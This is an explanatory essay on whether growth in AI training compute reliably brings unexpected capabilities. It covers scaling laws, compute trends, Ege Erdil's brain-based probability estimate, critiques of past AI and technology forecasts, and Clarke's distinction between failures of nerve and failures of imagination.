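# Does more computing power reliably bring unexpected AI capabilities, and what part should imagination play in forecasting them?

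## What does it mean to say that compute brings unexpected capabilities?

Compute is the amount of calculation used in training or running an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The largest training runs have grown about two billionfold since 2012. Over the same years, AI systems went from labelling photographs to writing software and helping to solve open problems in mathematics. Some forecasters infer that another large increase will bring abilities that today's systems lack altogether. The researcher Ege Erdil argues that present capabilities are therefore a poor guide to future ones. A person can accept some parts of this inference and reject others.

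### Compute, benchmarks and scaling laws

Researchers count compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of floating-point numbers, which computers use to represent decimals. The totals are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Three orders of magnitude is a factor of 1,000. Training GPT-3, a language model OpenAI announced in 2020, took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

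Developers use training compute once, to make a model by adjusting its billions of parameters until its outputs fit the training data. They use inference compute every time somebody uses the finished model. Both come from the same stock of chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy at least 200,000 processors, at a time when OpenAI had around 500,000 for all its work.

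Most public figures for training compute come from the research nonprofit Epoch AI, and Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* describes Epoch's methods. Some developers publish the number. For other models, Epoch calculates it from the model's design and training data, or from the chips and the training time. If those details are missing, Epoch may infer compute from the model's benchmark scores. Using those same models to test whether compute predicts performance would be circular. Epoch allows a margin of threefold either way on its most confident estimates and about thirtyfold on its most speculative ones.

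A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the model of that name in September 2026, reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a mathematics benchmark, and 99.9% on another benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. When scores are this close to 100%, a benchmark can measure almost no further progress. A capability is broader than a benchmark. It is a kind of task that a system can do at a useful level, and benchmark scores are only evidence of it.

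A scaling law is a fitted formula that links a model's error or score to its compute, size or data. Gwern Branwen, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay about GPT-3, works with this one:

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here C is training compute in petaflop/s-days (one of these is about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP), and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a loss of about 1.73. With 1,000 times more compute, the loss falls to about 1.24. The model's uncertainty drops from the equivalent of a blind choice among five or six options to one among three or four. The formula is a power law, so every tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by the same proportion, about 10%.

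The formula has no term for arithmetic, translation or any other task. Gwern says "I don't know" what a model would gain from the further fall of roughly 30% in loss, and knows of nobody who does. A small difference in loss can also correspond to a large difference in ability. Gwern estimates that a model that always chose correctly between "he" and "she" would beat one that guessed at random by less than 0.02 bits per character, out of a total loss of one or two bits.

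### How fast compute is growing

Our World in Data, in a note of 2 December 2026, estimates that the training compute of notable models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. Notable models include those that set a record or came into wide use. Training compute grew faster at first for frontier models, which Epoch AI defines as those in the top ten by training compute when they were released. Epoch found that it grew 5.3-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024, but slowed around 2018 to about 4.2-fold a year. Its tentative explanation for the slowdown is that early experiments were small for the hardware of the day, and that runs beyond about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters.

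For frontier language models, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which it updated in November, gives growth of 5-fold a year since 2020. That is a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, and at that pace a thousandfold increase takes a little over four years. Individual large models show a less even rise:

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Growth per year since the row above |
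|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | – |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 5.8× |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.5× |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 3.9× |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.7× |

The first four estimates come from Epoch AI, and the last is the highest in the data that Our World in Data presents. GPT-6 Astra used about 3,000 times as much compute as GPT-3, so compute has already increased by three orders of magnitude once, in a little over six years.

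The last row may reflect a slowdown or missing data. About half of the notable models have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones, and a twofold difference is within the margin of error of even a confident estimate. The trend is also becoming harder to sustain. Part of the growth has come from training for longer, but Epoch AI expects longer runs to stop being worthwhile once they reach about nine months, perhaps around 2027. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rises about 2.5-fold a year, so single training runs can keep growing 5-fold a year only if each takes a larger share of the world's chips or uses them for longer.

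"More compute" has also become ambiguous. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks it probably used more to develop GPT-5 overall, including experiments. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compares that growth with a 2.6-fold rise in raw computing capacity. Anyone who bases a forecast on "a thousand times more compute" has to specify which of these quantities they mean, because they don't grow at the same rate.

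### From the bitter lesson to the scaling hypothesis

Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is the best-known short statement of the idea. Drawing on 70 years of AI research, Sutton argues that general methods that exploit computation eventually win by a large margin, because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. In his account, researchers who build their own knowledge of a subject into a system make gains at first and then stall. In chess, a program using massive search defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that drew on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed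 detectors of edges and shapes.

In all of these cases, researchers had picked the task long before computation made machines better at it. Sutton's history is therefore good evidence about which methods benefit from compute, but much weaker evidence that compute produces abilities nobody was aiming for.

Gwern took that further step a year later, using GPT-3 as the example. The model was 117 times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2, and OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next piece of text. GPT-2 could do common language tasks such as summarising, but GPT-3 could pick up a new task from an instruction or a few examples in the user's prompt. Gwern calls this ability meta-learning, and OpenAI had not designed GPT-3 to have it.

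Gwern's explanation starts with the order in which a network learns. It learns letter frequencies first, then spelling, then which words tend to appear together. As these easy gains run out, the remaining errors are in passages where good prediction requires keeping track of who is alive or what happens to ice cream in a freezer. Arithmetic shows how a new ability could then appear. A network can at first do well by memorising sums, but no network can memorise all the sums in a large part of the internet. With enough data and parameters, the simplest way to predict the answers is to add. Under the strong scaling hypothesis, developers who keep enlarging a suitable network will keep getting more sophisticated behaviour in this way. Gwern contrasts this with a weak scaling hypothesis, which the essay attributes to the laboratory DeepMind. Under the weak hypothesis, researchers must still find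 the right algorithms piece by piece, and compute mainly helps them search.

The account is a conjecture about mechanism, and Gwern notes that it might have failed because the necessary text didn't exist or because the required scale was absurdly large. GPT-3 was evidence against those worries at one scale, but it couldn't show what would appear at the next.

### Four claims in one

People who say that compute brings unexpected capabilities may be asserting any of the following:

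1. Improvement: more compute makes AI better at what it already does.
2. Novelty: more compute brings capabilities that were absent before.
3. Surprise: the new capabilities exceed what forecasters expected.
4. Value: most of the economic gain from AI will come from these capabilities.

The claim that more compute improves models has the most support, though compute is not the only cause of improvement. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that increases in model scale accounted for about two-thirds of the gains in language models over the previous decade. New methods can also speed up improvement. On Epoch's index of capabilities, the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models of the older kind.

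More computing power can improve a system without giving it new capabilities. A 1997 chess machine with a thousand times the processing power would have played stronger chess and done nothing else. A modern general-purpose model can also simply get better at a particular kind of work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra completes 72.6% of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, compared with 65.7% for its predecessor, which took nearly twice as long. That is a useful gain in something the older model could already do. The distinction is not always so clear, because a system that becomes reliable enough to use has, in a sense, acquired a new capability by improving at an old task. Researchers call a capability emergent when small models score near zero on it and larger ones have it, but they disagree about how many of these jumps result from the choice of scoring rule.

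A capability can also be new without surprising anyone who had done the calculations. Decades ago the roboticist Hans Moravec projected from the falling cost of computing that the first sub-human AI systems would become feasible in the 2020s, and Gwern, writing in 2020, judged that the forecast was holding up. A result can be surprising without showing a new capability. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index, more than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. This shows that progress was faster than expected, but it does not identify any task that AI could not do before.

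The biggest leap is from surprising capabilities to valuable ones. GPT-3 learned to unscramble anagrams from a few examples in the prompt, which was remarkable for a program that only predicts text but had almost no economic value. A reliable household robot could be worth a great deal even though people have imagined one for generations. The value claim also compares new capabilities with old ones. To support it, a forecaster needs more than a long list of surprising capabilities, and has to estimate both what the new capabilities would be worth and what businesses would gain by making fuller use of the old ones.

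### Unexpected by whom?

Whether a capability is unexpected depends on what people believed beforehand, and people had different expectations before GPT-3. OpenAI had forecast that the gains from scale would continue. Most others, including Gwern, had expected diminishing returns. Gwern thought that the curves had begun to bend and that a model of 100 billion parameters might be the last one worth its cost. Even a reader who trusted OpenAI's curves could have missed the important part, how flexible the model would be in use, because the standard language benchmarks gave little hint of it.

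Forecasters may miss a capability entirely, or know of it but not foresee which systems will have it. Learning from examples in the prompt is usually cited as the first kind of surprise, but it fits the second better. The idea of meta-learning had a name before GPT-3. Researchers at DeepMind had already been surprised to see it arise in systems that learn from rewards, and one of them, Matthew Botvinick, described it as something that "just happens" under the right conditions. But nobody had specified that a text predictor of a certain size would have the ability, and Gwern knew of no one who had predicted quantitatively that it would appear where it did. How often AI does something "nobody had thought of" therefore depends a good deal on how finely one describes the capability.

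In other cases, people had named the capability but expected it to arrive later than it did. Every surprising benchmark success is of this kind, since somebody had to write the tasks before a model could pass them. Forecasters can check these errors because the prediction and the arrival both have dates. Better trend data might reduce them, and more imagination would not obviously help. Trends in compute have been fairly easy to extrapolate. Epoch AI calculated that growth of 4-fold a year from GPT-3 would have put the largest model at 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out at about twice that. But Epoch chose the growth rate with hindsight, and data from before GPT-3 would have allowed anything from 3-fold to 7-fold a year.

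Other capabilities were unexpected because people had considered them and thought them impossible. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, recalled that people in machine learning "simply didn't think that neural networks could do much". Gwern compares this to a story that the physicist Edward Teller told about Niels Bohr. In 1939 Bohr held that nobody could separate the uranium for an atomic bomb without turning the whole country into a factory. When he later saw the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, he told Teller he had been right, because the Americans had turned the whole country into a factory. Bohr was right about the physics but misjudged how much a government would spend. People who say that neural networks cannot do something may be making the same kind of assumption, that nobody will pay for a network large enough to try.

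People don't reliably remember which of these cases applied. In May 2022, two years after GPT-3 appeared, Gwern complained that researchers had gone from ignoring its lesson to treating it as "boringly obvious". Determining whether a capability was unexpected therefore requires forecasts written before it appeared.

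## Why might present capabilities be a poor guide to future ones?

Most AI forecasts start from what AI can do at the time of writing. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that this works badly over more than a few years, because AI will come to do many things it cannot do today. Erdil was a researcher at Epoch AI when the essay came out on 7 March 2025. Less than six weeks later, he and two colleagues announced Mechanize, a company that makes training data and tests for AI systems meant to automate work. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, put the potential market at the wages of all the world's workers, around $60 trillion a year. Erdil therefore gains if investors believe that AI will learn work it cannot yet do. According to Fortune, the announcement led some users of X to question Epoch AI's integrity. Readers can still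 check Erdil's argument, since he gives his historical examples and arithmetic.

### Extrapolation and first principles

Erdil compares two methods of forecasting. One is to extrapolate from what AI could do in the past and how fast it improved. The other is to estimate from first principles what a task should require, based on how much computation the human brain uses, how much training data exists, and how expensive it is to give a system feedback on its attempts. The second method needs no record of AI's performance on the task.

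Erdil thinks extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI already does at some minimal level. If scores on a benchmark have risen from 40% to 60%, a forecaster can extend the trend. For tasks that AI cannot do, or does very poorly, there is hardly any trend to extend. In 2025 Erdil counted robotics and remote office work among these tasks. Neither had good benchmarks, and he thought that even with good ones, a forecaster who extended the scores in a straight line might predict that success was decades or centuries away.

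Scores seldom rise in a straight line, and a straight-line forecast from scores near zero can be far off. Suppose a system succeeds on 1% of tasks and its odds of success double every six months. After the first six months, it succeeds on about 2%. A straight line through those two scores reaches 50% after 25 years, but the system reaches it in a little over three. A forecaster with only those two scores cannot tell which path the system will follow, or whether it will stay near zero.

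Erdil adds that forecasters who try to allow for new capabilities tend to imagine AI spreading slowly to similar tasks. In 2025 that meant picturing cheaper and better chatbots and image generators. He also holds that most of AI's future economic value will come from tasks it cannot yet do, so he rejects the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. His objection depends on this premise about value, because a forecaster could be wrong about which tasks AI will learn and still be roughly right about output.

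### The forecasts that Erdil criticises

Erdil takes his evidence from four older publications. The originals support him to very different degrees.

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated how many American jobs computers could take over. Erdil quotes its statement that computers' abilities depend on "the ability of a programmer to write a set of procedures or rules". He says deep learning proved this wrong, because language models do many tasks though nobody understands the computations inside them. But the statement comes at the start of a chapter in which Frey and Osborne go on to write that computers are no longer confined to rule-based tasks and are moving into every kind of work for which enough data exists. They even expected that algorithms would eventually learn to write programs from large collections of code.

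Frey and Osborne's mistake was in the kinds of work they treated as exceptions to automation: complex perception and handling of objects, creative work, and work that needs social intelligence. They thought computers unlikely to take these over within a decade or two. To estimate how much employment was at risk, they and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical classifier on those labels, using nine measures of what a job demands, such as originality, persuasion and finger dexterity, and applied it to 702 occupations. It put 47% of US employment at high risk. The classifier reproduced the researchers' labels well, but this showed only that their judgments were consistent, and it could not correct a mistaken belief that they all shared.

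When labelling jobs, they asked whether "state of the art" equipment could do all of a job's tasks, given enough data. This question supports Erdil better than the sentence he quotes, because it tied a forecast for the next two decades to the equipment of 2013.

Ten years later, Frey and Osborne asked in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* whether they had underestimated automation. They had rated journalists, scientists, software engineers, art directors and architects as low-risk occupations. In 2013 they had written that to make a subtle joke, a computer would need a store of knowledge as rich as a person's and some way of grading the results. "We now have both", they wrote in 2023. They had reasoned soundly from first principles about what a joke requires, but had not expected anyone to meet the requirements so soon.

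In the same article, Frey and Osborne forecast that scaling up existing models would do little to widen the scope of automation. They doubted that developers could find orders of magnitude more training data or would pay for much more compute. The largest known training run since then has used about 45 times as much compute as GPT-4's. Frey and Osborne also thought AI was better suited to recombining ideas than to making conceptual leaps. That view is harder to defend now that AI systems are helping to solve open problems in mathematics.

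Erdil's second example is the idea of AI as a "prediction machine". The economists Gans, Agrawal and Goldfarb argued in *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2016) that AI makes prediction cheap, just as semiconductors made arithmetic cheap. Cheap arithmetic first helped with accounting and data analysis. Later it replaced chemical film with digital photography, although people had never thought of photography as an arithmetic problem. The economists expected cheap prediction to spread in the same way, and gave driving as an example. Engineers could not write a rule for every situation on a city street, so they trained a system to predict what a human driver would do.

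Erdil says that generative AI overturned the view that AI is a prediction technology. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, who proposed that view, maintain in *Generative AI Is Still Just a Prediction Machine* (2024) that tools for writing and drawing are still prediction engines. This is a fair description of the mechanism, since GPT-3 learned by predicting text. But the same description fits both a fraud detector and a model that writes software, so it gives forecasters little help in working out which tasks AI will be able to do next.

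The 2016 article made one falsifiable forecast, that human judgment would become more valuable as machine prediction improved. One reader replied under the article that if a machine can predict what people would decide about an ethical question, it can adopt their decision. The driving example already works this way. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Gans had conceded that some judgment tasks would become prediction tasks, but they gave no way of telling which. This is a weakness in the framework, but it is different from the mistake Erdil describes.

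The third example is a table in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* (Ng, 2016). Andrew Ng, who then led AI work at the Chinese company Baidu, wrote that almost all recent progress came from systems that take an input A and quickly produce a simple response B. A photo tagger, for example, turns a picture into labels. Erdil points out that the table omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, the capabilities that stood out in 2025.

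Although the table is good evidence of how much AI changed in nine years, it does little to show that Ng forecast badly. He was telling executives what AI could do for them in 2016, and he said a breakthrough might well make "higher levels of intelligence possible". His rule was that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a person less than a second, but he did not claim that longer tasks were out of reach.

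Early signs of several of the missing capabilities were also visible at the time. IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and researchers published generative adversarial networks, an early method of generating images, in 2014. Frey and Osborne had written about algorithms that learn to program. A well-informed person in 2016 could have named at least three of Erdil's five capabilities. It would have been much harder to foresee that a single kind of model would have most of them by 2025.

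Robin Hanson's extrapolation fits Erdil's argument best. Hanson, an economist and former AI researcher, returned to an AI conference in 2012 and was most impressed by a system that wrote sentences about short videos, though human judges rated only 27% of its sentences true. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that AI had come 5–10% of the way to human-level ability in twenty years, without noticeable acceleration, and a few other veterans of the field roughly agreed. At a constant rate, reaching human-level ability would take 200 to 400 years in total. Hanson concluded that at least a century remained.

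When asked in 2013, Claire Cardie estimated that natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, had come 20% of the way in twenty years. At that pace, the remaining 80% would take another 80 years. In 2023, GPT-4 scored in about the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam.

Hanson's result also depended heavily on whom he asked. In AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (HLAI stands for human-level AI), Asya Bergal applied the same straight-line calculation to a larger survey of machine-learning researchers from 2016:

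| Who answered | Responses | Median years to human-level AI, counted from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts, 2012–2017 | about 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in their subfield | 8 | 142 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in their subfield | 69 | 24 |

Two-thirds of the people in the 2016 survey thought progress was accelerating, which linear extrapolation does not account for. AI Impacts suggests that veterans gave longer estimates partly because most of the progress was recent, so the slow early years lowered the average rate they had seen. A forecaster who asked more people and accounted for the acceleration could therefore have extrapolated without reaching Hanson's conclusion. His case counts more against assuming a constant rate of progress than against extrapolation in general.

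### An estimate from the human brain

Erdil's alternative begins with the fact that people can do the tasks in question. The brain proves that a physical system can do them, and its resources suggest how much a machine would need. He lists four things that together should be enough for a neural network to perform any cognitive task that a person can:

1. Inference compute of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly what researchers estimate the brain performs.
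2. Training compute of 10²⁴ FLOP. A person lives for about a billion seconds before the age of 30, and 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴.
3. A good enough training algorithm. The size of the human genome implies that the algorithm takes up much less than 100 megabytes. Evolution found it with much less than 10⁴⁵ FLOP, a ceiling that Erdil derives from the thermodynamic limits on useful computation over evolutionary history.
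4. As much training data as a person takes in while growing up and learning.

The best-known earlier estimate of this kind is Ray Kurzweil's. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second per connection, to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. In 1999 he combined a figure of about this size with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and predicted human-level AI for 2029. His figure for the brain is 20 times Erdil's and would raise the training requirement to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about what OpenAI used for GPT-4. When training compute grows 5-fold a year, a 20-fold difference moves the date by less than two years.

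Erdil thinks developers can already supply the compute and, for most tasks, the data. GPT-6 Astra's training run used more than 900 times his figure of 10²⁴ FLOP. AI still fell short of people in many areas when he wrote, so he concluded that developers lacked the right algorithm.

In this calculation, researchers use compute to search for a better algorithm, which is closer to Gwern's weak scaling hypothesis than to the strong one. Someone who doubts that larger versions of today's models will learn anything new could still accept the calculation.

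Nobody knows how much searching is necessary. Erdil therefore spreads his probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between what developers have spent so far, probably 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ FLOP in total, and evolution's ceiling of 10⁴⁵. Statisticians call this a log-uniform prior. A prior is a set of probabilities that a person starts with before looking at more specific evidence. Under this one, the search is as likely to end between 10³⁰ and 10³¹ FLOP as between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁴¹. He expects the running total to grow about 1,000-fold by the end of the decade, which covers three of the remaining orders of magnitude:

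P = log₁₀(1,000) / (45 − 30) = 3/15 = 20%

Erdil then halves the model's answer in case the model is wrong, which leaves a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He considers this too low, though he does not know by how much. Unlike evolution, developers can make up for an inferior algorithm with more training and inference compute, and can spread the cost of one training run across all copies of a model. Even so, the 10% estimate leaves a 90% chance that human-level AI comes later, and Erdil has argued elsewhere for long timelines.

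Erdil also uses the comparison with the brain to predict which tasks AI will master first. He draws on Moravec's paradox, the observation that it is easier to make computers do well on intelligence tests than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. In his view, people have highly efficient algorithms for seeing and moving but not for science, so machines should catch up in science sooner. By contrast, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had concluded in 2023 that tasks requiring scientific skills were harder for language models to automate. The near-perfect scores of 2026 on difficult mathematics benchmarks support Erdil's view. But a graph in his essay shows that reasoning models had already begun to raise mathematics scores when he wrote, so someone extrapolating from that trend could have made the same forecast.

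### How much the answer depends on the prior

The 20% comes from three inputs: the compute already spent, the upper limit on the search, and the growth by 2030. Changing them one at a time gives these results, before any discount for model error:

| Spent so far (FLOP) | Upper limit (FLOP) | Growth by 2030 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 10⁴⁵ | 1,000× | 3/15 = 20% |
| 10²⁶ | 10⁴⁵ | 1,000× | 3/19 = 16% |
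| 10³⁰ | 10⁴⁰ | 1,000× | 3/10 = 30% |
| 10³⁰ | 10⁵⁰ | 1,000× | 3/20 = 15% |
| 10³⁰ | 10⁴⁵ | 80× | 1.9/15 = 13% |

A limit of 10⁴⁰ is reasonable, because Erdil himself says that evolution needed much less than 10⁴⁵. A higher limit is also possible, because evolution's total limits what human researchers need only if they search at least as efficiently as evolution did, and nobody has shown that they do. The 80-fold growth in the last row is based on the compute available for the search growing 2.5-fold a year, the same rate as the computing power of newly sold AI chips, from March 2025 to the start of 2030.

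The estimate looks more robust than it is because the answers stay between 13% and 30% even though some inputs change by a factor of 100,000. The calculation uses only orders of magnitude, so even a huge error in an input has a modest effect. The assumption that every order of magnitude is equally likely has a much larger effect, and Erdil chose it because he saw no simple way to narrow the range.

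That assumption has the odd consequence that someone who watched AI make no progress would become increasingly confident that success was near. Suppose developers reach 10³³ FLOP without finding the right algorithm. Twelve orders of magnitude remain, so the next thousandfold increase has a 3/12, or 25%, chance of success. If it fails, the one after has a 33% chance, and if that also fails, the next has a 50% chance.

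In practice a forecaster would revise the prior after seeing results. Fast progress on many kinds of task is a reason to put more weight on the nearer orders of magnitude, and persistent failure at handling objects is a reason to put more on the distant ones. Erdil refuses to anchor on present capabilities, so his calculation leaves out this evidence.

The calculation also assumes that compute limits the search. Researchers may instead be waiting for slow physical experiments, or for an idea that more compute does not make more likely. The calculation estimates only the probability of finding a set of algorithms that beats the human brain, whereas the essay is mainly about the many separate tasks that AI might learn on the way. An employer cannot infer from a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030 whether AI will be able to do a bookkeeper's whole job by then. The estimate is still a reason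 to reject the near-zero probability that a straight line through Hanson's figures implies.

### Hindsight and claims that nobody can score

Erdil chose forecasts that readers in 2025 already knew to be too low, and a critic could as easily collect forecasts that were too high. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. He had no long record of AI performance to extrapolate from, and reasoned from a theory of how people solve problems. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analyses another optimistic forecast, by the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, who hoped that a group of scientists could make a significant advance in a single summer. In 1985, a critic could have used these examples to argue that forecasters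 should never trust first principles.

Kurzweil is Erdil's main example of a successful first-principles forecaster, but the date he predicted is still three years away. Kurzweil was also more confident about hardware than about software. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he expected that in about twenty years $1,000 would buy as much computation as a human brain performs, but called it "more controversial" whether the software would exist. Erdil uses his prior to fill that same gap between hardware and software. Kurzweil's 1999 book made many other predictions for 2019, and when 34 volunteers scored 105 of them, they judged about half to be plainly false. Several of the worst concerned virtual reality and are weak evidence about his brain calculations, but the results show how easy it is to pick a single good forecast from a long list.

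Forecasters also mix the two methods more than Erdil's contrast suggests. Kurzweil extrapolated Moore's law, and Erdil extrapolates the total compute spent on AI. Frey and Osborne reasoned about what a joke requires. The practical choice is often between extrapolating performance and extrapolating resources. Compute has grown more steadily than most benchmark scores, but a forecaster who relies on it needs some way to tell which tasks a given amount of compute makes possible, and comparison with the brain gives only a rough answer. Erdil says he objects to extrapolation "used by itself", and that narrower position is easier to defend against these replies than his general preference for first principles.

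The claim that AI will learn to do new things is also very hard to disprove. A supporter can count any surprise as a success, and if none has come by 2030, can say that one may still come in 2031. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's phrase "failure of imagination" has the same limitation, because it is easy to apply after a surprise. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* describes how hard Kurzweil's predictions are to score. Luu reviewed the records of several futurists and found John Naisbitt's predictions too vague to score and most of Jacque Fresco's too far in the future.

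Sceptical forecasts can be just as hard to disprove. Frey and Osborne expect the old obstacles to automation to remain "in the absence of major breakthroughs". If AI overcomes them, a defender of the forecast can say that there was a breakthrough. The reasoning models that appeared from 2024 onwards could count as a breakthrough or as a new way of using more compute, and the forecast fails only if they count as the latter.

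The roboticist Rodney Brooks has shown how to avoid this. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01*, Brooks (2019) began grading the predictions he had made a year earlier about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight. Each prediction has a date, the last in 2050, and he planned to grade himself every year.

By that standard, Erdil's forecast of a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030 is only partly testable. It has a date, but there is no agreed test for "human-level AI", and a single 10% forecast is compatible with either outcome. His prediction that AI will master scientific reasoning before manual skills is easier to check. To test the wider argument, forecasters of both kinds could take the same list of tasks on which current systems score near zero, agree what would count as success on each, and give a probability for each by a fixed date. If AI then succeeded at half of the tasks when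 the extrapolators had expected a tenth, that would be evidence for Erdil's argument of a kind his historical examples cannot provide.

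## Does imagination improve technology forecasts?

Forecasters who stop extrapolating from what AI can do today need another source of ideas about what it might do later, and imagination is the obvious one. But they also have to estimate how likely each imagined future is, and psychologists have found that people often think an outcome is more likely when it is described in more detail.

### Failures of nerve and failures of imagination

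In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), Clarke sorted mistaken claims that something is impossible into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, forecasters have all the relevant facts but will not accept the conclusion that follows from them. In a failure of imagination, they reason correctly from the known facts, but the decisive facts are still undiscovered and they do not admit this possibility. Clarke thought failures of nerve were more common.

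His best-known example of a failure of nerve is the American astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could make a practical flying machine. In *Is the Airship Coming?*, published in September 1901, Newcomb reasoned that doubling every dimension of a machine increases its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold. He concluded that the first successful flyer would carry nothing heavier than an insect, and that carrying a man would take a new metal or a new force. The geometry is correct, but lift also rises with the square of speed, so a larger machine can compensate by flying faster. The Wright brothers flew in December 1903. According to Clarke, writers such as George Cayley and Octave Chanute had already published the basic facts of aeronautics.

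Newcomb had imagination, but being open to surprises in general did not help him judge a particular machine. In the same essay, he pictured people overcoming gravity and travelling above the atmosphere, and he expected the new century's progress to come "along lines that no one can anticipate". He used this expectation as an argument against flight, because the inventions people had sought for centuries were not the ones that had arrived.

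Clarke's example of a failure of imagination is the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that people could never know the chemical composition of the stars. Astronomers later worked it out with the spectroscope, which separates starlight into its colours. Comte's mistake was to say "never". Clarke does not blame him for failing to think of the spectroscope, because he believes nobody could have. Comte could have allowed some probability for an unknown method, but he could not have described it or said when it would arrive.

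Whether a missed AI forecast was a failure of imagination or of nerve depends on what people knew at the time. When Frey and Osborne rated software engineers as safe from automation in 2013, nobody had published the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, or measured how steadily such models improve with scale, so their miss looks like a failure of imagination. By 2023 the transformer and the scaling trend were both well known, so Frey and Osborne's doubt that developers would pay for much more compute looks more like a failure of nerve. But someone could accept a scaling law for loss and still reasonably doubt that a particular capability would follow, so many missed AI forecasts combine the two failures.

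The remedies differ, because a forecaster who lacks nerve needs to take existing measurements seriously, and more imagination can't replace that. Calculations from first principles also fail if the assumptions are bad. In 1941 the astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off for every pound it carried to the Moon and back. Clarke put the true figure, with 1962 technology, at very roughly one ton per pound. Campbell's mathematics was right, but he had assumed a wasteful route and such slow acceleration that the rocket burned most of its fuel fighting gravity.

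Both of Clarke's categories cover forecasts that were too cautious. He thought too much imagination was much rarer than too little, but some of his own forecasts went too far. In an article from about 1970 on life in 2001, he wrote that ultra-intelligent machines would probably exist by then. He also expected that within ten years homes would have a console with a screen, camera and keyboard for exchanging messages and reading newspapers. He described the device well, but it arrived later than he said. In the same article he suggested, about as vividly, that people could in a few decades develop a more intelligent animal, perhaps from the chimpanzee, to work as a household servant.

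### How often old technology forecasts came true

One way to test imaginative forecasters is to score long lists of their predictions. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Kahn, a former nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, was a pioneer of scenario analysis, in which planners write out several possible futures in detail.

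Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, checked how the list had turned out. Eight experts rated each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking). About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or better, which Albright counted as accurate. The highest-rated forecasts included cheap high-capacity communication, widespread business use of computers, and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the lowest-rated.

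It is hard to say whether 45% is good because, as Muehlhauser (2016) points out in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, there is no 1967 poll of other experts on the same 100 innovations to compare it with. The forecasters' confidence is easier to judge. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the forecasts. This could mean only that they thought each innovation had a good chance, but the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, suggests that they were more confident than that. They would have bet on these at odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 (probabilities between 17% and 83%), so Muehlhauser infers that they gave each item on the main list more than 83%.

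The Brier score shows what this overconfidence cost them. It is the average squared difference between a forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If Kahn and Wiener gave every innovation a probability of 90%, and 45% of them happened, their score was:

0.45 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.55 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.45

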